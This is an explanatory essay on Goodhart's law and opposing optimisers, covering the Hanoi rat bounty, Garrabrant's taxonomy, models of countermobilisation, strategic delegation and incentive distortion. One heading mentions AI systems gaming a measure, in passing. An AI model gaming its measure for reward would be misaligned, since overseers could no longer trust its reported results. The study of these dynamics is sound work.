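# When pursuing a stated value backfires: Goodhart's law and opposing optimisers

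## What it means for the pursuit of a value to backfire

The pursuit of a value backfires when an actor pushes harder for something it wants and, because of how other people react, gets less of it than a gentler effort would have brought. The idea draws on economics, game theory and political science, and AI safety researchers have also taken it up. Much of the writing starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical measure tends to become unreliable once somebody uses it as a target.

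A well-documented case comes from Hanoi in 1902. The French colonial government feared that bubonic plague would arrive from southern China. Its doctors had recently learnt that rat fleas carry the disease, and the city's new sewers were full of rats. The sewer workers went on strike rather than hunt them, so in April the city offered the public a few cents per rat. The historian Michael Vann later found the daily counts in a French archive. He told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that they started at a few hundred, often ran between 7,000 and 14,000, and on one day passed 20,000.

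City officials did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they asked for only the tails. Vann says in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018) that after about three months, officials discovered live rats with no tails just outside Hanoi. People in suburban villages had set up rat farms, where they cut off the tails and released the animals to breed again. Others were smuggling in rats from all over Tonkin, in northern Vietnam.

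The fraud in Hanoi is well attested, but it is at best plausible that the city also ended up with more rats, a question the usual telling leaves out. Vann describes the farms and the smuggling but gives no figure for the living rats. The economist Bibek Debroy, in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), wrote that the city had more rats when the scheme ended than when it began, but he gave no source.

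Economists more often tell this story about cobras. They say the British in Delhi paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras for the reward, the government cancelled the scheme, and the breeders released their snakes. The evidence for this is poor. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* reports a search of newspapers and government papers that found no breeding operation or prosecution. The society is a conservation group with its own reasons to dislike the story, but it quotes its documents at length. An 1873 newspaper reported an allegation of breeding in Madras and doubted it in the same sentence. Naturalists whom the Bombay government consulted in 1887 called the idea "highly improbable". The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" only in 2001.

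In 1877, Bombay officials argued against a higher reward for dead snakes because it would "put a premium on breeding them". They cited no breeders, but they saw that the effect of a higher reward depends on what people do to earn it.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy. They could not set inflation directly, so each targeted a monetary aggregate, which is one way of adding up the money in the economy. Each bank picked the aggregate that had moved most steadily with national income in the past. Britain adopted a new system of monetary management in 1971, and Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, called the experience of running it "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). By 1975 the old relationships between the aggregates and national income had broken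 down in many countries. The oil shock and a property crash accounted for some of this, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets.

In a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), which held the conference, identifies this paper as the first reference to Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997.

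According to the same account, this happens because a change in how the authorities control people gives those people a reason to change their behaviour to meet the target. Goodhart adds that the authorities want to report success, so they may ignore manipulation they notice.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell similarly said that the more a quantitative social indicator counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that he arguably made this point before Goodhart.

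A goal is what an actor wants more of, such as a city safe from plague. A proxy is a measure the actor uses in place of the goal because it can be observed or rewarded, such as the number of rat tails. Either one becomes a stated value once others know the actor is pursuing it, whether the actor announced it or they worked it out. Optimisation pressure is how much effort, selection or reward the actor applies, so paying four cents a tail applies more pressure than paying one.

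### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory behind AI safety, argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that Goodhart's law covers at least four distinct mechanisms. He illustrated each with an example about basketball and height.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind. Height helps in basketball, but a randomly chosen seven-foot person would probably lose to the best player in the game, who at the time of writing stood 6′3″. This happens because a proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. If ability and noise both follow a bell curve and vary by the same amount, a candidate who scores ten points above average on the proxy is, on average, only five points above average in ability. A stricter cut-off still selects better players, as long as very large errors are rare, but they are not as good as their scores suggest.

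In causal Goodhart, the actor tries to change a cause by acting on its effect. For example, someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a proxy reaches values far outside the range in which it used to work. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, grew that tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.

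Adversarial Goodhart occurs when a proxy fails because other agents with different goals respond to its use. In Garrabrant's example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height.

Only this last failure needs another agent. Noise, causation and the limits of the human body don't change when people learn that a scout is looking for tall players. A player lies about his height only if he has learnt that the scout wants tall players, and if he wants a contract more than he wants the scout to find good players. A bigger contract gives him more reason to lie. Garrabrant considers the adversarial mechanism the main one behind Goodhart's original law, which fits Goodhart's own remarks about people adjusting to meet the target.

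Manheim and Garrabrant sort the variants partly by who causes the collapse. The regulator, meaning whoever is using the measure, causes it in the causal variant, and an agent with its own goals causes it in the adversarial variant. They divide the adversarial variant into two cases. In one, agents exploit a measure that the regulator already uses to choose among options. In the other, which they call a cobra effect, the regulator pays people to raise the measure and so changes what they want. They note that the colonial episode behind the name is only "supposed". Hanoi's bounty fits the second case, because villagers had no use for rat tails until the city began to buy them. The later *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who alter their own data to get a better score from a published prediction formula.

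*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's regressional variant is not really Goodhart's law. If seven-footers are still better at basketball on average than shorter people, height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. That seems right as a reading of Goodhart's sentence, although the effect is real under any name. The post also complains that the adversarial category is far broader than the others, and that only this category is defined in terms of agents, while the rest are statistical. David Manheim agreed in reply that it was less clear than the others and needed more work.

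### When nobody has mismeasured anything

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) defines a multi-agent optimisation failure as one in which an agent that can do well in some scenarios behaves in ways that "negatively affect its own outcome" because of the actions of one or more other agents. The harm in this definition falls on the optimising agent. The system as a whole need not fail, and nobody need be malicious.

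Some of Manheim's cases involve agents who want the same thing. Suppose several research groups all care about scientific progress and compete for a fixed pool of money. Each can raise its share by putting more resources into its bid, but it then has fewer left for research. Bidding only changes how the money is divided, so every group would gain if they all bid less. He notes that grant-seeking can use up enough resources to leave a net loss.

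No one in that example has to cheat on a measure, so the problem is wider than proxies. An actor can measure its goal perfectly and still lose ground by pursuing it. A group that wants a law repealed can count the votes in parliament accurately, then lose some of them because its campaign alarmed people who had not been paying attention. A firm that wants a larger market share can track it with reliable sales figures while its rivals match every price cut. In both cases the measure is still accurate, but the return on effort has changed because others now react to what the actor does.

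Goodhart did not claim this. His sentence is about statistical regularities used for control, and when the actor measures the goal itself, there is no proxy that could stop tracking it. One could stretch the law to fit by treating "more effort brings more of the goal" as the regularity that collapses. Manheim's definition is close to this reading, since it allows the learned relationship between actions and the goal to change, as well as the one between a metric and the goal. Still, it is better to keep the two claims apart, because evidence that people game measures does not show that campaigns create their own opposition or that rivals cancel out each other's efforts.

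The narrow and the wide claim both involve an opposing optimiser, which is another agent that adapts to the pressure in a way that sets back the goal, whether or not it means to. Hanoi's rat farmers were one example. Vann reads their scheme as resistance to colonial rule, and it was also a source of income, but the motive made little difference to a city trying to get rid of rats.

### Diminishing returns, blunting and backfire

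A disappointing result does not prove that pressure toward a goal has backfired. We can split the effect of extra pressure into a direct effect, which is what the pressure would do to the goal if nobody reacted against it, and a response effect, which is what it does through others' reactions. With a bounty, the direct effect comes from the honest hunting that the city wants to buy, and the response effect comes from the farming and the releases.

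The table gives invented figures for a city choosing how much to pay per rat tail. Each entry is the weekly reduction in the number of rats, compared with having no bounty.

| Bounty per tail | Direct effect only | With a mild response | With a strong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 cents | 1,600 | 1,100 | 700 |
| 3 cents | 1,900 | 1,200 | −200 |

With honest hunting alone, the second cent removes 600 more rats and the third only 300, because hunters catch the easy rats first. These are ordinary diminishing returns. Nobody is working against the city, and each extra cent still removes more rats.

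The mild response is a case of blunting, in which others' reactions cancel part of the gain but more pressure still advances the goal. At three cents, farmed rats offset 700 of the 1,900 that hunters kill. The city may well decide that the net reduction of 1,200 is not worth the money, but if it cares only about reducing the number of rats, it should keep raising the price.

With a strong response, the second cent backfires, because the added pressure leaves the goal at 700 instead of 800. The city is still better off at two cents than with no bounty, so someone who compared the policy only with doing nothing would call it a success and miss that a lower price worked better. At three cents, the city is worse off than with no bounty. People usually mean this extreme when they say that a policy backfired, but here the backfiring began with the second cent.

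All three situations can look alike from inside, since in each the latest increase delivers less than the one before. A manager who mistakes diminishing returns for backfire will call off a push that is still working. Mistaking backfire for diminishing returns is probably more harmful, because people naturally respond to a shortfall by pushing harder. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, point to similar formal attempts to separate cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from those where it does harm.

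Vann's evidence does not show whether Hanoi's bounty on rat tails backfired or was only blunted. Some people cut off a wild rat's tail and let the animal go, and others smuggled in tails from the countryside. Both practices were blunting at most, since they wasted the city's money without adding rats. The rat farms could have caused a true backfire, but only if they put more rats into the city than the extra hunting took out, and establishing that would require a count of live rats.

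### Who responds, and why

The likely outcome depends a good deal on the responders' motives. Four matter most, and a person can act on more than one.

Some people game the measure because they want the reward that comes with it, and often they don't oppose the goal. If the city had been able to check that each tail came from a dead wild Hanoi rat, the rat farmers would have had to hunt or find other work. Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and adversarial Goodhart are mainly about people who game a measure for its reward.

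Others oppose the goal or the means of reaching it, and better measurement does not win them over. Hanoi's authorities met such hostility when they turned to harsher methods, quarantining the sick, burning belongings and often whole homes, and seizing corpses. Vann told Franceschini that the authorities judged these measures more effective than the bounty, but the measures also angered the population. Countermobilisation occurs when such anger leads people to organise against a policy or campaign.

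A third group consists of rivals who want the same thing for themselves. They may wish the actor no harm and even admire its aims, as research groups competing for the same funding might. Each rival makes its best response, the action that best serves its own aims given what the others are doing. If the best response is to match every increase in effort, an actor can double its effort and still get the same share as before, which leaves it worse off by the effort it added.

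Finally, some people use the value as leverage. A kidnapper is interested in the child only because the parents love it, and a family that will visibly pay any ransom is a better target than one that won't. Such a responder only has to be able to damage the thing at stake and know how much the actor would give up to protect it. He doesn't have to want it himself or affect any measure, so the danger comes from how much the actor cares and how plainly it shows.

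## Working out whether more pressure will lower the result

One calculation covers all four kinds of responder. Let x be the pressure an actor applies and G the amount of the goal it ends up with. Other people choose an action of their own, y, which depends on how hard the actor pushes. If y(x) is their best response to pressure x, the result is G(x, y(x)), and a small increase in pressure changes it at the rate

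dG/dx = ∂G/∂x + (∂G/∂y) × (dy/dx).

The first term is the direct effect. The second is the response effect, which is how much each unit of the others' action changes the goal, times how much of that action one more unit of pressure causes.

Extra pressure backfires when the response effect is negative and larger in size than the direct effect. If the response effect is negative but smaller, extra pressure still improves the result, but by less than the direct effect alone would. If the response effect is positive, it adds to the gain.

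In the invented figures for the rat bounty, the third cent has a direct effect of 300 rats a week. Its response effect is −200 in the mild case and −1,200 in the strong one.

Either factor in the response effect can be close to zero, which makes the effect small. A campaign may infuriate many people who have no way of affecting the outcome, or it may depend on a committee that could block it tomorrow but doesn't care enough to try. Neither group does the campaign much harm at present, though the committee would if it began to care.

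The formula covers only small changes in pressure. If others' reaction jumps at some level of pressure, the derivative does not exist there, and one has to compare the results at two levels directly. G also leaves out the resources the actor uses, unless the goal is something like profit, which already has costs subtracted.

### An opponent who stays at home until provoked

Suppose a group campaigns to change a policy. Let z be the policy's position, where zero is today's position and higher numbers are closer to what the group wants. The group's pressure raises z by x and an opponent's effort lowers it by y, so z = x − y. The model and its numbers are only an illustration.

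The opponent's ideal policy is at −b, which is b units away from today's position in the other direction. It chooses y to minimise

k(z + b)²/2 + y²/2.

The first part is the opponent's dislike of the policy, which grows with the square of the policy's distance from the opponent's ideal, and k is how much the opponent cares. The second part is the cost of the opponent's effort. The opponent must also pay a fixed cost, F, to organise before it can act, for instance by finding members and hiring staff. Let k = 1, b = 4 and F = 9.

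An organised opponent adds effort until the burden of the next unit equals the loss it prevents. The burden is y and the loss prevented is x − y + b, so the opponent stops at y = (x + b)/2, and the policy settles at z = (x − b)/2.

If the opponent doesn't organise, its loss is (x + b)²/2. Organising halves that loss but adds a fixed amount, F = 9, so the opponent gains by organising only when (x + b)²/4 is greater than 9. With b = 4, this happens once x is greater than 2.

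Up to x = 2, nobody organises and the policy moves one unit for each unit of pressure. Just above 2, the opponent enters with an effort of about 3 and the policy falls to about −1, which is worse for the group than if it had never campaigned. After that, each unit of pressure moves the policy by half a unit. The policy returns to today's position at x = 4, but it doesn't get back to 2, its level just before the opponent organised, until x = 8, which is four times the pressure.

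At x = 5 the policy stands at 0.5. If the group pushes slightly harder, the direct effect is 1 per unit and the response effect is −0.5, so the policy improves. The group would be right that more pressure now helps, but it could easily miss that stopping at x = 2 would have produced four times as much policy change.

Reducing the pressure may not restore the earlier result either. If F is a one-off cost that the opponent has already paid, cutting the pressure to 2 leaves the opponent in place and the policy at −1, and giving up altogether leaves the policy at −2. If the opponent has to pay F every year, it will disband when the pressure falls to 2, and the group can return to its earlier success.

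### When an opponent can do more than blunt

Now suppose b = 0, so the opponent likes today's policy and only resists change. If it has already organised, or if organising costs nothing, it adds half a unit of effort for each unit of pressure, and the policy ends up at x/2. The opponent halves the campaign's effect at every level of pressure but never makes it backfire.

A more passionate opponent would still only reduce the campaign's effect. For any k, an organised opponent adds k/(1 + k) units of effort per unit of pressure, which is always less than one. With k = 9, the opponent cancels nine-tenths of the pressure, and the remaining tenth still takes effect.

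This follows from quite weak assumptions. Suppose each extra unit of effort is harder for the opponent than the last, and each further move in the policy bothers it more than the last. If the group pushed harder and the policy ended up lower than before, the opponent would be making more effort against a policy that bothered it less, so it would do better to ease off.

A reversal therefore requires an addition to the model, and a fixed cost of organising is enough. With b = 0 and F = 9, the opponent does not organise until x = 6, when the policy drops from 6 to 3. This is a backfire, although the group still has more than it started with. The policy falls below its starting point only if the opponent also has aims of its own, and with F = 9, b must be more than 3.

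The table gives the policy's position, z, in the three cases.

| Pressure x | Dormant opponent with its own aims (b = 4, F = 9) | Dormant opponent who likes today's policy (b = 0, F = 9) | Organised opponent who likes today's policy (b = 0, F = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Just above 2 | about −1 | about 2 | about 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Just above 6 | about 1 | about 3 | about 3 |
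| 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

An opponent who finds it hard to organise will tolerate more pressure before responding, so a long period without opposition is weak evidence that nobody objects. That opponent will also push back harder. When k = 1, the policy drops by the square root of F when the opponent enters. If F were 16 and b were still 4, the group could raise the policy to 4 before the opponent entered, and would then lose all of that gain at once.

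Opponents with moderately strong aims are the most likely to push the policy below its starting point. If b is above 6, the opponent dislikes today's policy so much that it organised before the campaign began. The campaign then starts from a worse position, but every unit of pressure improves that position.

Pressure can also produce a reversal without any fixed cost if it changes what the opponent wants. Suppose the campaign angers an organised opponent, so that b rises with x. The policy is still at (x − b)/2, so it falls if each extra unit of pressure moves the opponent's ideal away by more than one unit. Real cases of countermobilisation could involve either mechanism. A campaign can keep its pressure below a threshold, but if its methods are causing the anger, it needs different methods.

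### Pressure that keeps a rival out

In the campaign model, more pressure draws an opponent in. *Strategic Pre-Commitment* (Munoz-Garcia, 2017) describes a market where it has the opposite effect. A firm with a monopoly earns 1,000. If a rival enters, the firm does best by setting a moderate price, which earns it 400 and the rival 50. The firm may threaten to slash its prices, but the rival enters anyway because it knows the firm won't want to follow through.

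If the firm first spends 500 on technology that lowers its production costs, low prices become its best reply to entry, and an entrant would lose 25. The rival therefore stays out, and the firm earns 700. A monopolist with no potential rival would not make this investment, because it would earn 1,000 without it.

Pressure has opposite effects in the two models. The campaign makes staying out worse for the opponent, because the policy moves further from what it wants, whereas the investment makes entering less profitable for the rival. Someone deciding whether to push harder can ask whether doing so will make staying out worse or joining less rewarding for people who are not yet involved.

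The deterrence also depends on the rival seeing the investment before it decides whether to enter. If it can't see the investment, its decision can't depend on what the firm actually spent, so the firm does better to save its money. The rival expects this and enters, and profits are again 400 and 50.

### Hiring a manager who wants something else

An investment in machinery is one kind of commitment, meaning a binding and visible limit on one's own future choices, made to change what others do. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that handing decisions to someone with different aims can also serve as a commitment. Economists call this strategic delegation. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, applied the idea to companies and argued that when firms affect one another, those that try to maximise profit need not earn the most.

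*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models the idea in two stages. First, each owner, who cares only about profit, chooses how to pay a manager. The managers then see each other's contracts and decide how much to produce. An owner can reward sales as well as profit, and adjusts the basic salary so that the manager's total pay is no higher than it would be elsewhere.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 − Q, where Q is their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 30 units, the price is 40, and each firm earns a profit of 900.

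Suppose one owner adds a bonus of 22.50 per unit sold. That owner's manager now wants to sell more at any given price, and the rival's manager knows it. The rival still maximises profit, so its best response to the higher output is to cut its own to 22.5 units. The firm with the bonus makes 45 units and earns a profit of 1,012.50 at a price of 32.50.

If the rival had stayed at 30 units, the extra output would have lowered the price to 25 and the firm's profit to 675, so the direct effect is a loss of 225. But the rival cuts its output, which raises the price by 7.50 on each of the firm's 45 units. This response effect adds 337.50, so the firm gains 112.50 overall.

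The owner couldn't get this result by just announcing an output of 45 units. If the rival made 22.5 units, a manager who cared only about profit would make 33.75, and the rival would expect that. The bonus works because it changes what the manager wants to do.

The other owner can do the same, and when both choose their bonuses freely, each settles on 18 per unit. Each firm makes 36 units, the price falls to 28, and each firm earns 648. The table shows one firm's profit when the only choices are a bonus of 18 or none.

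| | Rival offers no bonus | Rival offers a bonus of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm offers no bonus | 900 | 576 |
| Firm offers a bonus of 18 | 1,008 | 648 |

The bonus raises a firm's profit whatever its rival does. Yet when both firms use it, each earns 252 less than if neither did. Neither gains by dropping its bonus alone, since its profit would fall to 576. Customers benefit from the lower price.

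Each owner's contract is a best response to the other's, so an owner who tests it while holding the rival's contract fixed will find that it works. To see the loss, the owner has to compare the outcome with what would have happened if neither had signed such a contract.

A firm with a better product than its rival can sometimes escape this trap. Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo (2021), in *Our product is unique*, model two firms whose products differ in quality and whose managers act as though their own product were more distinctive than it is. When the products are close substitutes and the quality gap is large enough, the better firm earns more than it would if neither firm delegated to a manager, but the other firm never does.

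The advantage also shrinks as the number of competitors grows. Fershtman and Judd prove that owners move towards rewarding profit alone as the number of firms increases without limit. In the example above, ten firms would each choose a bonus of about 8, and a hundred would each choose less than 1. With that many firms, one firm's bonus has little effect on the others' output, which leaves only the direct cost of producing too much. A bonus also gains nothing if the rival's manager has fixed orders to make exactly 30 units, because the rival's output won't change in response.

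### Why competing on price reverses the advice

In the example, a firm's best response to a rival's higher output is to produce less. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. Actions are strategic complements when the best response to a rival doing more is to do more as well. Prices are usually complements, because a firm can charge more when its rival raises its price. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer showed in *Multimarket Oligopoly* that this difference helps determine whether an aggressive move brings a strategic benefit or a strategic cost.

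Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete on price, each owner wants a manager who is less keen on sales than a profit-maximiser would be. Such a manager charges more, the rival's manager follows, and the first owner gains from the rival's higher price. Both owners do this, and this time both earn more than they would with profit-maximising managers. Sklivas (1987) also found that delegation moves firms that compete on quantity towards perfect competition and firms that compete on price towards collusion.

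*Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment whose payoffs illustrate the contrast. In the version with complements, which matches two firms setting prices, managers who care only about their own firm's profit would charge 6.67, and each owner would earn 44.4. If each owner makes the manager put a weight of 0.6 on the firm's own profit and 0.4 on the rival's, the price rises to 12 and each owner earns 67.2.

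In Potters and Yang's version with substitutes, managers with undistorted incentives would earn the owners 73.5 each. The equilibrium contracts make managers value harm to the rival, and profits fall to 67.2. Potters and Yang chose the numbers so that both versions would end at the same profit, but in the other version profits rise to reach it.

An action that looks like a clear improvement can therefore provoke a harmful reaction. If a firm invests in cheaper production, it will want to sell more. A rival that competes on quantity will respond by producing less, but one that competes on price will cut its own price, which takes back some of the gain. Munoz-Garcia lists cost-cutting under price competition as an investment to avoid if the aim is to influence the rival.

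### What people did in the laboratory

*Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2004) reports the first laboratory test of the quantity model, with 72 students in Berlin. Some students played owners and chose between a contract based on profit and one with a sales bonus. Others played managers, who saw both owners' contracts and then picked an output. In theory, owners will choose the bonus every time, but they chose it in only 16 to 27 per cent of cases, depending on whether they kept meeting the same rival and how many times managers picked an output before owners chose contracts again.

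Huck and colleagues think that cooperation between owners to keep profits up explains some of the result. But cooperation usually declines as subjects gain experience, while the share of plain profit contracts held up or grew in the versions where managers made four output choices a year. In one of these versions, every owner chose the plain contract in the last five rounds, even though they met a random rival each time.

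The managers' behaviour explains more. When only one firm had a bonus, the manager without one should have cut output to 16 units while the other made 28. Instead, managers without a bonus cut back less, averaging between 20.6 and 23 units, and those with a bonus expanded less, averaging between 23.9 and 26.3. An owner who offered a bonus therefore earned less than if both owners had rewarded profit alone.

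Huck and colleagues suggest that people dislike earning less than someone else and will pay to prevent it. If so, a response function calculated from monetary payoffs alone can have the wrong size and might even have the wrong sign. In earlier experiments by the same team, in which one firm chose its output before the other, some followers raised their output when the leader did.

Later results fit the theory better. Potters and Yang ran ten sessions with 180 subjects in Tilburg, in which owners set a manager's incentives by choosing a weight between 0 and 2 on their own payoff. The rival owner's payoff got 1 minus that weight, so a weight above 1 rewarded the manager for hurting the rival. With substitutes, the predicted weight was 1.4, and owners chose 1.38 on average.

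With complements, the theory predicted that principals would choose a weight of 0.6, making their managers less aggressive. They chose 1.19 on average, which made the managers slightly more aggressive. The managers had already behaved more cooperatively than the theory predicted, so a principal had little to gain by encouraging more cooperation. Principals did choose less aggressive weights with complements than with substitutes, as the theory predicted.

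Potters and Yang also describe field evidence on executive pay. In industries where firms compete on quantity, pay based on revenue became more common as the industry grew more concentrated, but only after a new rule made firms disclose their pay contracts. This fits the idea that a contract can influence a rival only if the rival can see it. They warn that this evidence is hard to interpret, because executives' pay may shape how firms compete.

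The experiments support the claim that people sometimes distort an agent's aims to influence a rival, though the evidence is clearer for substitutes than for complements. They give less reason to trust the exact size of the predicted gain, because the gain depends on the rival backing down as much as is in its financial interest.

### Almost every game rewards some distortion

The effect behind delegation extends well beyond markets with two firms. A player may act on a payoff that differs slightly from their true one, perhaps because of altruism, spite, overconfidence or concern for status. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, proved that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion like this, some amount of it gives the player a higher true payoff than having none.

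"Almost every" has a technical meaning here. There are exceptions, such as games in which neither player's action affects the other, but they are so rare among all possible games that a small random change to the payoffs would nearly always remove them. The published version, *What to maximize if you must* (2007), states the result for almost every family of distortions.

The proof uses the same split into direct and response effects. If a player is already choosing the best action given what the other player does, ∂G/∂x is zero, because otherwise a small change would improve the result. A slight distortion therefore does almost no direct harm. But it does change what the other player does, and unless that change has no effect on the first player, the first player can gain by distorting in one direction or the other.

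In the delegation example, a small bonus costs the owner much less directly than it gains from the rival's response. Suppose one owner offers a bonus of 3 per unit. The firm then makes 32 units instead of 30, and the rival cuts its output from 30 to 29. If the rival had stayed at 30, the owner's profit would have fallen from 900 to 896, but the rival's cut adds 32, bringing it to 928. A bonus of 1.50 costs only 1 directly and gains 15.50. Halving the distortion cuts the direct cost to a quarter but the gain only by about half, so a small enough distortion raises profit.

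A companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2006), shows which way the distortion should go when two players have the same payoffs and options. The direction depends on whether more of the other player's action helps or hurts, and on whether the actions are substitutes or complements. If a rival's output hurts a firm and the rival retreats from aggression, the firm gains by being more aggressive than its true interest suggests. If a rival's higher price helps the firm and the rival follows price rises, the firm gains by being less aggressive.

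According to the theorem, if others know exactly what an actor wants and adapt to it, the actor could usually do better by wanting something slightly different, as long as the others knew this. That could mean wanting more of the goal or less of it, so the theorem does not imply that people should pursue their goals less hard. Even a helpful kind of change is harmful in some amounts, as when a sales bonus is large enough to ruin the firm that offers it.

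The proof also works only if people can vary their choices by small amounts. If the options are simply to sue or not to sue, a slight distortion may change nobody's decision, and then the argument about small losses and larger gains doesn't apply. The same is true for a player who is already at the limit of what is possible.

A more serious practical limit is that Heifetz and colleagues show the benefit only for a player whose opponent has no distortion. Their proof also implies that natural selection or imitation would not produce a population of pure payoff-maximisers, since a distorted newcomer would do better. But it doesn't follow that everyone gains once distortions have spread. In their worked example, players overestimate the return on their own actions, which has the same effect as a sales bonus. If we apply this example to our two firms, whose products are practically identical,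 selection leads to an overestimate of about 18 per unit. This matches the bonus both owners chose and leaves each of them with 648.

### How much others need to see

All of this requires others to know something about the player's real aims. Heifetz and colleagues extend the same example to players who can see each other's preferences in only some encounters. With the two firms' figures, the overestimate that survives is about 18 when preferences are always visible, 9.5 when they are visible half the time, and 2 when they are visible in one encounter out of ten. It disappears only when they are never visible. This part of the argument relies on the example, because games with hidden preferences usually have many possible equilibria and the general proof does not cover them.

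A player would like to look distorted while acting on the true payoff, and so get the response without losing anything by it. Opponents will ignore appearances that can be faked without loss. Heifetz and colleagues therefore consider a case in which pretending lowers a player's payoff in proportion to the square of the gap between appearance and reality. With the same figures and a loss of one per squared unit, selection leads to players who actually overestimate their returns by about 14.7 and appear to overestimate them by about 18.4, so most of the distortion their opponents see is real.

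## When people or AI systems game the measure

People who game a measure want the reward attached to it and are indifferent to the goal behind it. A teacher whose pay depends on test results may be glad when her pupils learn, but if she finds a way to raise the results that is easier than teaching, her pay gives her a reason to use it.

Gaming often only makes a policy less effective, as when smugglers brought rat tails into Hanoi. To make the policy backfire, gaming has to damage the goal as well as the measure. It can do so by drawing effort away from useful work that nobody measures, or by distorting the information the actor uses to make decisions.

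### Exploiting the errors in a score

Manheim and Garrabrant give a short model of how an agent can exploit a score without altering it. The regulator scores each option as M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is what the regulator wants and X is the error in the score. The agent has its own goal, G_A, and knows how the regulator will score the options. The agent first narrows the options to those with a high M_A = G_A × X, and the regulator then picks the highest-scoring options that remain.

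G_A × X is high for options that are good for the agent and overrated by the score, and also for options that are bad for the agent and underrated, since two negatives multiply to a positive. The agent wants the overrated options to win, and it can safely include the underrated ones because they will lose.

Suppose a city hires a consulting firm to draw up a shortlist of road repairs, and will fund the two projects with the highest scores. Each project's score is its quality, which is 4 or 6, plus an error of +2 or −2. Each project also either earns the firm 1 or costs it 1. There are eight projects, one for each combination. If the city scored all eight, it would fund the two that score 8, both of which have a quality of 6. Instead, the firm shortlists only the four that either earn it money and have an error of +2, or cost it money and have an error of −2.

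| Project | Quality | Error | City's score | Worth to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +2 | 8 | +1 |
| B | 4 | +2 | 6 | +1 |
| C | 6 | −2 | 4 | −1 |
| D | 4 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

The city funds A and B, which have an average quality of 5. The whole shortlist has the same average, so the city would have done as well by drawing lots, and its scoring now benefits only the firm. The shortlist looks fair because its average quality matches that of the full set and half the projects on it would cost the firm money.

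Scoring projects does worse than drawing lots if the firm profits only from the poor ones. Suppose every project of quality 4 earns the firm money, every project of quality 6 costs it money, and the city can fund only one. The firm then shortlists B and C. The city picks B, which has a quality of 4, when drawing lots would have given it an average quality of 5.

### Effort moves to whatever is measured

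An error-free measure can still distort behaviour if it covers only part of a job, because a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use this effect to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

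Suppose a teacher will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides them between teaching reading, which is tested, and writing, which isn't. Her work in each subject is worth the square root of the hours she spends on it. If the school asks for an even split, the total value is √20 + √20, or about 8.9.

The school then adds a bonus for reading scores. Only the hours she spends on reading now earn extra money, so she stops teaching writing. Even if she works 50 hours a week to earn the bonus, the total value falls to √50, or about 7.1. She would have to teach reading for 80 hours a week to make up for the lost writing.

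Even the smallest bonus does this damage here because the teacher has no preference between the subjects. A teacher who cares about writing would give up only a few hours of teaching it for a modest bonus, and her longer working week might make up for those hours.

Weak incentives, or none, are best when a measured task and an unmeasured one compete for the same time, when doing more of the first can't make up for doing less of the second, and when people work reasonably well without a bonus. Strong incentives suit a job with one measurable task. It can therefore help to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks doesn't draw effort away from the others.

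### Applicants who know the rule

*Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters, studies a related problem in which a decision-maker publishes a rule for accepting applicants. Applicants respond by changing their features, such as the entries in a credit file, whenever acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The decision-maker wants to sort them by what they were like before the change, so the best rule has to allow for how they will react to it.

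Suppose a lender wants borrowers whose true score is at least 60. A loan is worth 15 to each applicant, and applicants can pay 1 to raise their score by a point without becoming more likely to repay. If the lender sets the bar at 60, everyone with a true score above 45 gets a loan. If it sets the bar at 75, only people with a true score of 60 or more find it worth reaching. The lender then gets the borrowers it wanted, but many of them have spent money on inflating their scores.

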